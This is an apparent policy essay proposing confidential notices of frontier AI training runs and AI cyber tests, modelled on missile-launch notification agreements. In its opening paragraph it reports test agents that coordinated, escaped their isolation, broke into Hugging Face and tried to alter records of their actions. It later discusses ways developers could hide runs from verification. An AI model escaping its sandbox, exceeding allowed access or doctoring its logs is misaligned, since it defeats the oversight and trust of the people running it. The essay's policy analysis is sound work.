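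The cyber test most closely resembles a launch. In July 2026 about 1,200 OpenAI agents were supposed to take tests of their hacking abilities in isolation from one another. According to Chan and colleagues, they coordinated through a makeshift message board, gained unauthorised access to the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They also tried to alter the records of what they had done. If they had broken into a Chinese ministry instead, its network defenders would have seen a coordinated intrusion from the United States, with no way of knowing it was an accident. Like the Russian radar crew in 1995, they would have detected a real event without knowing the reason for it.

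Other states, however, can see a missile test even when it goes to plan, whereas they see a cyber test only if it goes wrong. Announcing every cyber test would therefore mean sending many notices about events that nobody abroad would detect, and each notice would reveal a little about the sender's abilities. The 2023 workshop excluded cyber risks, which is awkward because they include the closest parallel.

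### The notice, field by field

The draft below uses one form for training runs and cyber tests. All the entries are invented. The launch column combines what the 1988 agreement requires with the later New START form.

| Field | Launch notice | AI notice: training run | AI notice: cyber test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activity | ICBM or SLBM launch | Training of a new general-purpose model | Test of AI agents' ability to break into networks |
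| Operator | None beyond the launching state | Name of the company | Name of the company or agency |
| Size band | One launch or several | 5 × 10^26 to 2 × 10^27 FLOP | 1,000 to 4,000 agents |
| Start window | Date, valid for four days | 1 to 14 March, lasting 60 to 90 days | 3 March, 09:00, to 5 March, 09:00 UTC |
| Place | Launch area and impact area | Texas, one site | Internet addresses that the test site uses |
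| Purpose | None | Commercial release | Safety evaluation before release |
| Contact | Risk reduction centre | AI centre, with a serial number | AI centre, and a person who can stop the test |

The impact area is the most useful entry in a launch notice because it shows a warning officer that the missile will come down somewhere harmless, which sensors can soon confirm. A training run has no equivalent, because the finished model could end up anywhere and its developer may not yet know what it will be able to do. Testers often discover a model's abilities only after training.

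The purpose field is a weak attempt to fill that gap, because a company may train a model for commercial release and later license it to an army. Launch notices don't need the field because a missile's flight from a known test range to an empty piece of ocean is already good evidence of a test.

For the cyber test, a list of internet addresses partly serves the purpose of an impact area. Defenders who detect an intrusion from one of those addresses have a possible explanation and someone to call. But escaped agents might take over other computers and attack from there, so an intrusion from an unlisted address could still come from the test.

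Each size band spans a factor of four. Bands spanning a factor of ten would put a run of 10^27 FLOP in the same category as one nearly ten times larger. An exact figure would give competitors a good idea of the developer's plans.

### Trigger, lead time and recipient

The rules for sending the notice matter as much as its contents:

| Choice | 1988 agreement | Training run | Cyber test |
|---|---|---|---|
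| Trigger | Any ICBM or SLBM launch | Approval of a run planned to exceed 10^26 FLOP | Approval of a test in which AI agents attack computer systems |
| Lead time | 24 hours | 30 days | 24 hours if the test uses the public internet; otherwise the notice is sent only if the test escapes |
| Validity | Four days | 14 days for the start, and until the size band changes | The stated hours |
| Recipient | Risk reduction centre | The other country's AI centre | The same, and the agency that defends its networks |
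| Confidentiality | Confidential | Confidential | Confidential, but network defenders may receive the addresses |

The draft requires notice when a company authorises a training run, rather than when a government judges a project dangerous. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026), which proposes that governments notify legislatures about certain military uses of AI, points out that if the duty depends on the government's own finding, officials can avoid it by never making the finding. It proposes requiring notice when someone authorises the operation. The same trigger suits training runs, because a company that spends billions of dollars on one has to approve it at some point and will have estimated its size by then. California also uses the draft's threshold of 10^26 FLOP, so the largest American developers already have to know whether a model exceeds it.

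A worked example shows why the lead time is so much longer than for a missile. Suppose a company trains a model with 10^27 FLOP on 200,000 chips. Each chip can perform 2 × 10^15 operations per second, but achieves only 40% of that in practice because it spends time waiting for data and for other chips. Together the chips perform

200,000 × 2 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 1.6 × 10^20 operations per second.

Dividing 10^27 by that rate gives 6.25 million seconds, or about 72 days. The result depends heavily on the assumptions. The run would take 96 days at 30% use, or 145 days with half as many chips. Chan and colleagues say that current training runs can take three months or more, so the example is realistic.

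The 24 hours' notice of a missile launch gives the message time to reach the warning officers before the launch. If the other government received notice a day after the 72-day run began, the run would be only 1.4% complete. Even after a week, the chips would only be nearing 10^26 FLOP.

Speed therefore matters little for the training notice. The 30 days give the other government time to ask what the run is for, compare the answer with its own intelligence and raise objections while the developer can still change its plans. That government then has another 72 days before the model exists. The best argument for requiring notice before the start is that a company finds it much harder to change or stop a run once its chips are in use.

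The notice also comes too early to cover what the model can do, which is what a rival would most want to know. A second message after the run would help. The agreement between Russia and China requires one within 48 hours of a launch. An AI version could confirm that the run had finished, give the final size band and state whether the developer had found any serious cyber or biological abilities. The last item would be the most useful and the hardest to obtain, because it would show a rival what the model was good for.

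The cyber test's most important notice is the warning that something has escaped. It can't wait for the usual checks, because defenders may be deciding within the hour whether they are under attack. The developer should therefore fill in the form before the test and leave it with the duty officer, who needs advance permission to send it. Most tests would then stay secret, but a warning could still go out quickly. Tests that deliberately use the public internet are riskier and easier for outsiders to notice, so the developer should announce them a day ahead.

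The 14-day window for starting a training run is as long as a notice between Russia and China stays valid. Training runs often start late because chips or power arrive late. A new notice would be needed only if the start slipped by more than two weeks or the planned size moved into another band.

Elmgren and Koh would have the State Department and China's foreign ministry receive the notices, each with support from a technical body. China's would be the Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates AI. They prefer civilian offices because military channels are more likely to close during a political quarrel. The draft also keeps the notices bilateral. Sending them to every government, as under the Hague Code, would reassure more countries but make it much harder to keep a company's plans confidential.

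### Testing the draft against old failures

Norway's 1994 letter apparently went to the wrong office, and an AI notice could easily go astray in the same way. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* names nine American bodies with some role in governing frontier AI, from the Treasury to the National Security Agency, and says that none of them is clearly responsible for evaluating models or for diplomacy about their risks. China has a similar problem. Norway had told the embassies that no reply was needed, but the simplest protection is a receipt from the office that has to use the message, as well as from the centre that receives it.

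For an escaped cyber test, that final office is the agency that defends national networks. For a training run, it is harder to say who should read the notice, because no one monitors for training runs in real time. An intelligence analyst might file it, but it would help only if someone remembered it when a strange report arrived months later. Regular messages would help keep the offices in practice. In 2024 Belfield expected only a few companies to be capable of frontier runs, each once or twice a year, which might mean about ten notices a year. That is too few to train a staff, so Elmgren and Koh's suggestion of routine non-emergency exchanges makes sense.

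India's BrahMos launch in 2022 was outside the scope of its agreement with Pakistan. The draft AI notice would have a similar gap if it covered only planned activities. Even if it also covered incidents, its definition of an incident could leave gaps. Elmgren and Koh define an incident as an event in which an AI system endangers life or property in a way that "requires an urgent large-scale response". The break-in at Hugging Face might not have met that standard. Elmgren and Koh would also exclude clearly adversarial incidents attributed to a state. That is reasonable after an investigation, but in the first hours neither side may know whether the incident was an accident.

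The policy memo *Incident reporting* sets numerical thresholds instead. Governments would report an AI incident within 48 hours if it killed or seriously harmed more than one person, cost more than $200,000, or seriously breached or disrupted critical infrastructure for over an hour. Numbers leave less room for excuses, but $200,000 is a low threshold for a large company, so reports of ordinary software failures might fill the channel. An intrusion outside critical infrastructure that broke nothing might not qualify, even though it could look like espionage.

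The draft needs a broader emergency rule that requires the sender to report any AI system's unauthorised entry into another country's networks within an hour of discovering it, even if nobody yet knows the cause or the damage. This rule would have required a message about the Hugging Face agents if they had entered a Chinese system. It would not cover physical incidents, such as the planned boarding of a Chinese cargo ship based on a chatbot's false report. A general duty to explain anything that might look hostile would cover that case, but only if officers recognised how their mistake looked from abroad.

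A declared activity could also hide an undeclared one. In the worked example, the notice allows for a run of up to 90 days, but the declared training takes only 72. In the remaining 18 days, the same chips could perform about 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP, enough for a second run well above the threshold. Even without spare days, the developer could hide a second run by understating how efficiently its chips were working.

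The known way to rule out a hidden run is to account for the chips' time. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes how a data centre could record what all its chips did and show that too few hours remained for a forbidden run. A verifier would check some of the records by repeating the computation in a data centre that both sides trusted. A simple notice does not provide the access and equipment this would require, so the draft cannot rule out a hidden run.

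It deals better with a declared cyber test that serves as cover for a real attack. The notice only has to state that it explains the test but gives no permission for it. The other country may block the listed addresses and treat any intrusion as an incident, and the contact person must stop the test on request. An attacker would gain little from announcing its own addresses on those terms.

### Difficulties that missiles do not have

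Private companies carry out most frontier training, while governments launch their own test missiles. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) cites this as one of the main differences between AI and nuclear weapons. A government cannot announce a training run that it doesn't know about, and American federal law does not require companies to report their plans. Even if it did, announcing a run would give Beijing commercial information about a company whose models American officials accuse Chinese competitors of copying.

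The best reply is that there are few such companies and governments have ways to make them cooperate. Belfield would let developers buy large numbers of advanced chips only if they accept oversight. Confidential notices that give size only in bands would also protect most of the information a competitor could use. Godek and Elmgren would include industry representatives in the dialogue. Governments could solve this problem, but the United States would need a new law or a set of agreements with its developers, and China would need to require notice of training as well as of public services.

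Developers can also spread a run over several sites. If the company in the example divided its chips equally among 20 data centres without losing speed, each would have 10,000 chips and perform only 5 × 10^25 FLOP, which is below the threshold. The draft therefore applies the threshold to the whole run, wherever it takes place, and the "place" field can list several regions. This relies on developers reporting honestly. To catch those that don't, Scher and Thiergart think inspectors might have to monitor even fairly small data centres, because groups of about 5,000 chips could carry out a large run together.

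Compute thresholds become outdated quickly. Suppose better methods halve the computation needed for a given level of ability every eight months. A model that takes 10^27 FLOP today would then take 10^26 in a little over two years, and a newer model with the same abilities would soon fall below the threshold. Developers can also keep improving a finished model without another large training run. Meanwhile, as chips get cheaper, more companies can afford to cross the old threshold, so the centres could receive more notices about less important models.

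Better methods are a reason to lower the threshold, while cheaper chips are a reason to raise it. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) accepts that technical thresholds are always imperfect and recommends monitoring and renegotiating them. Two governments could manage a yearly review, especially if they could add a test of ability, such as whether a model can break into a defended network. The 1988 agreement has needed no such reviews because what counts as an ICBM has not changed in 38 years.

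A more serious problem is that a training run lacks outside signs. If each chip in the example needs 1.5 kW, including cooling, the site uses about 300 MW. Satellite images would show a building of that size and its power lines. But the same chips would use a similar amount of power while answering customers' questions, and Scher and Thiergart doubt that power readings could reliably distinguish training from this use if a state were trying to hide a run. Fujimoto and Benz contrast this with the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, under which inspectors measured neutrons to distinguish a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked the same. Experts have no comparable measurement for AI.

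A government could therefore omit the notice of a training run without causing alarm, so the other side may trust the notices less.

A missing notice can still be discovered, because releasing a very large model reveals that the company gave no earlier notice, and employees may talk. Governments could also agree to better checks. Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips through their narrow supply chain instead of searching for hidden data centres, and say physical inspections could begin without new technology. Aarne and Petrie describe processors attached to AI chips that could verify what the chips had done, but governments would first have to trust the design. Launch agreements need almost no such measures because satellites already verify launches. A simple AI notice has no good substitute for satellites when a state keeps its model to itself.

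The remaining objection is that a notice could provoke the rival it was meant to reassure. A government that hears of a run four times larger than any of its own may hurry to start a bigger one. Chan and colleagues warn that if a state expected AI to turn a modest military lead into a decisive one, its rivals might have reason to take or threaten preemptive action. The notice would also give those rivals the location and date of the run. The data centre in the example would stay in the same place for all 72 days, whereas a missile leaves its launch site within seconds of being fired.

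Secrecy carries a similar danger, because a government that knows nothing may assume the worst. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) argues that without early agreements against secrecy, countries may be unable to trust that others have no hidden AI projects. Rivals can also learn of most very large data centres from construction, chip orders and company announcements, so a notice would often add only the timing and purpose. Announcing a commercial run that everyone expects would probably add little provocation.

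The reply is much weaker for a run that would put one country clearly ahead. A rival that correctly understood an accurate notice would still have reason to fear the run, and more information would not remove that fear. This problem has never arisen with launch notices, because a missile test seldom changes the balance of power by itself. The draft names only a region, which makes an attack slightly harder to plan but also makes it harder to match the notice to a particular data centre.
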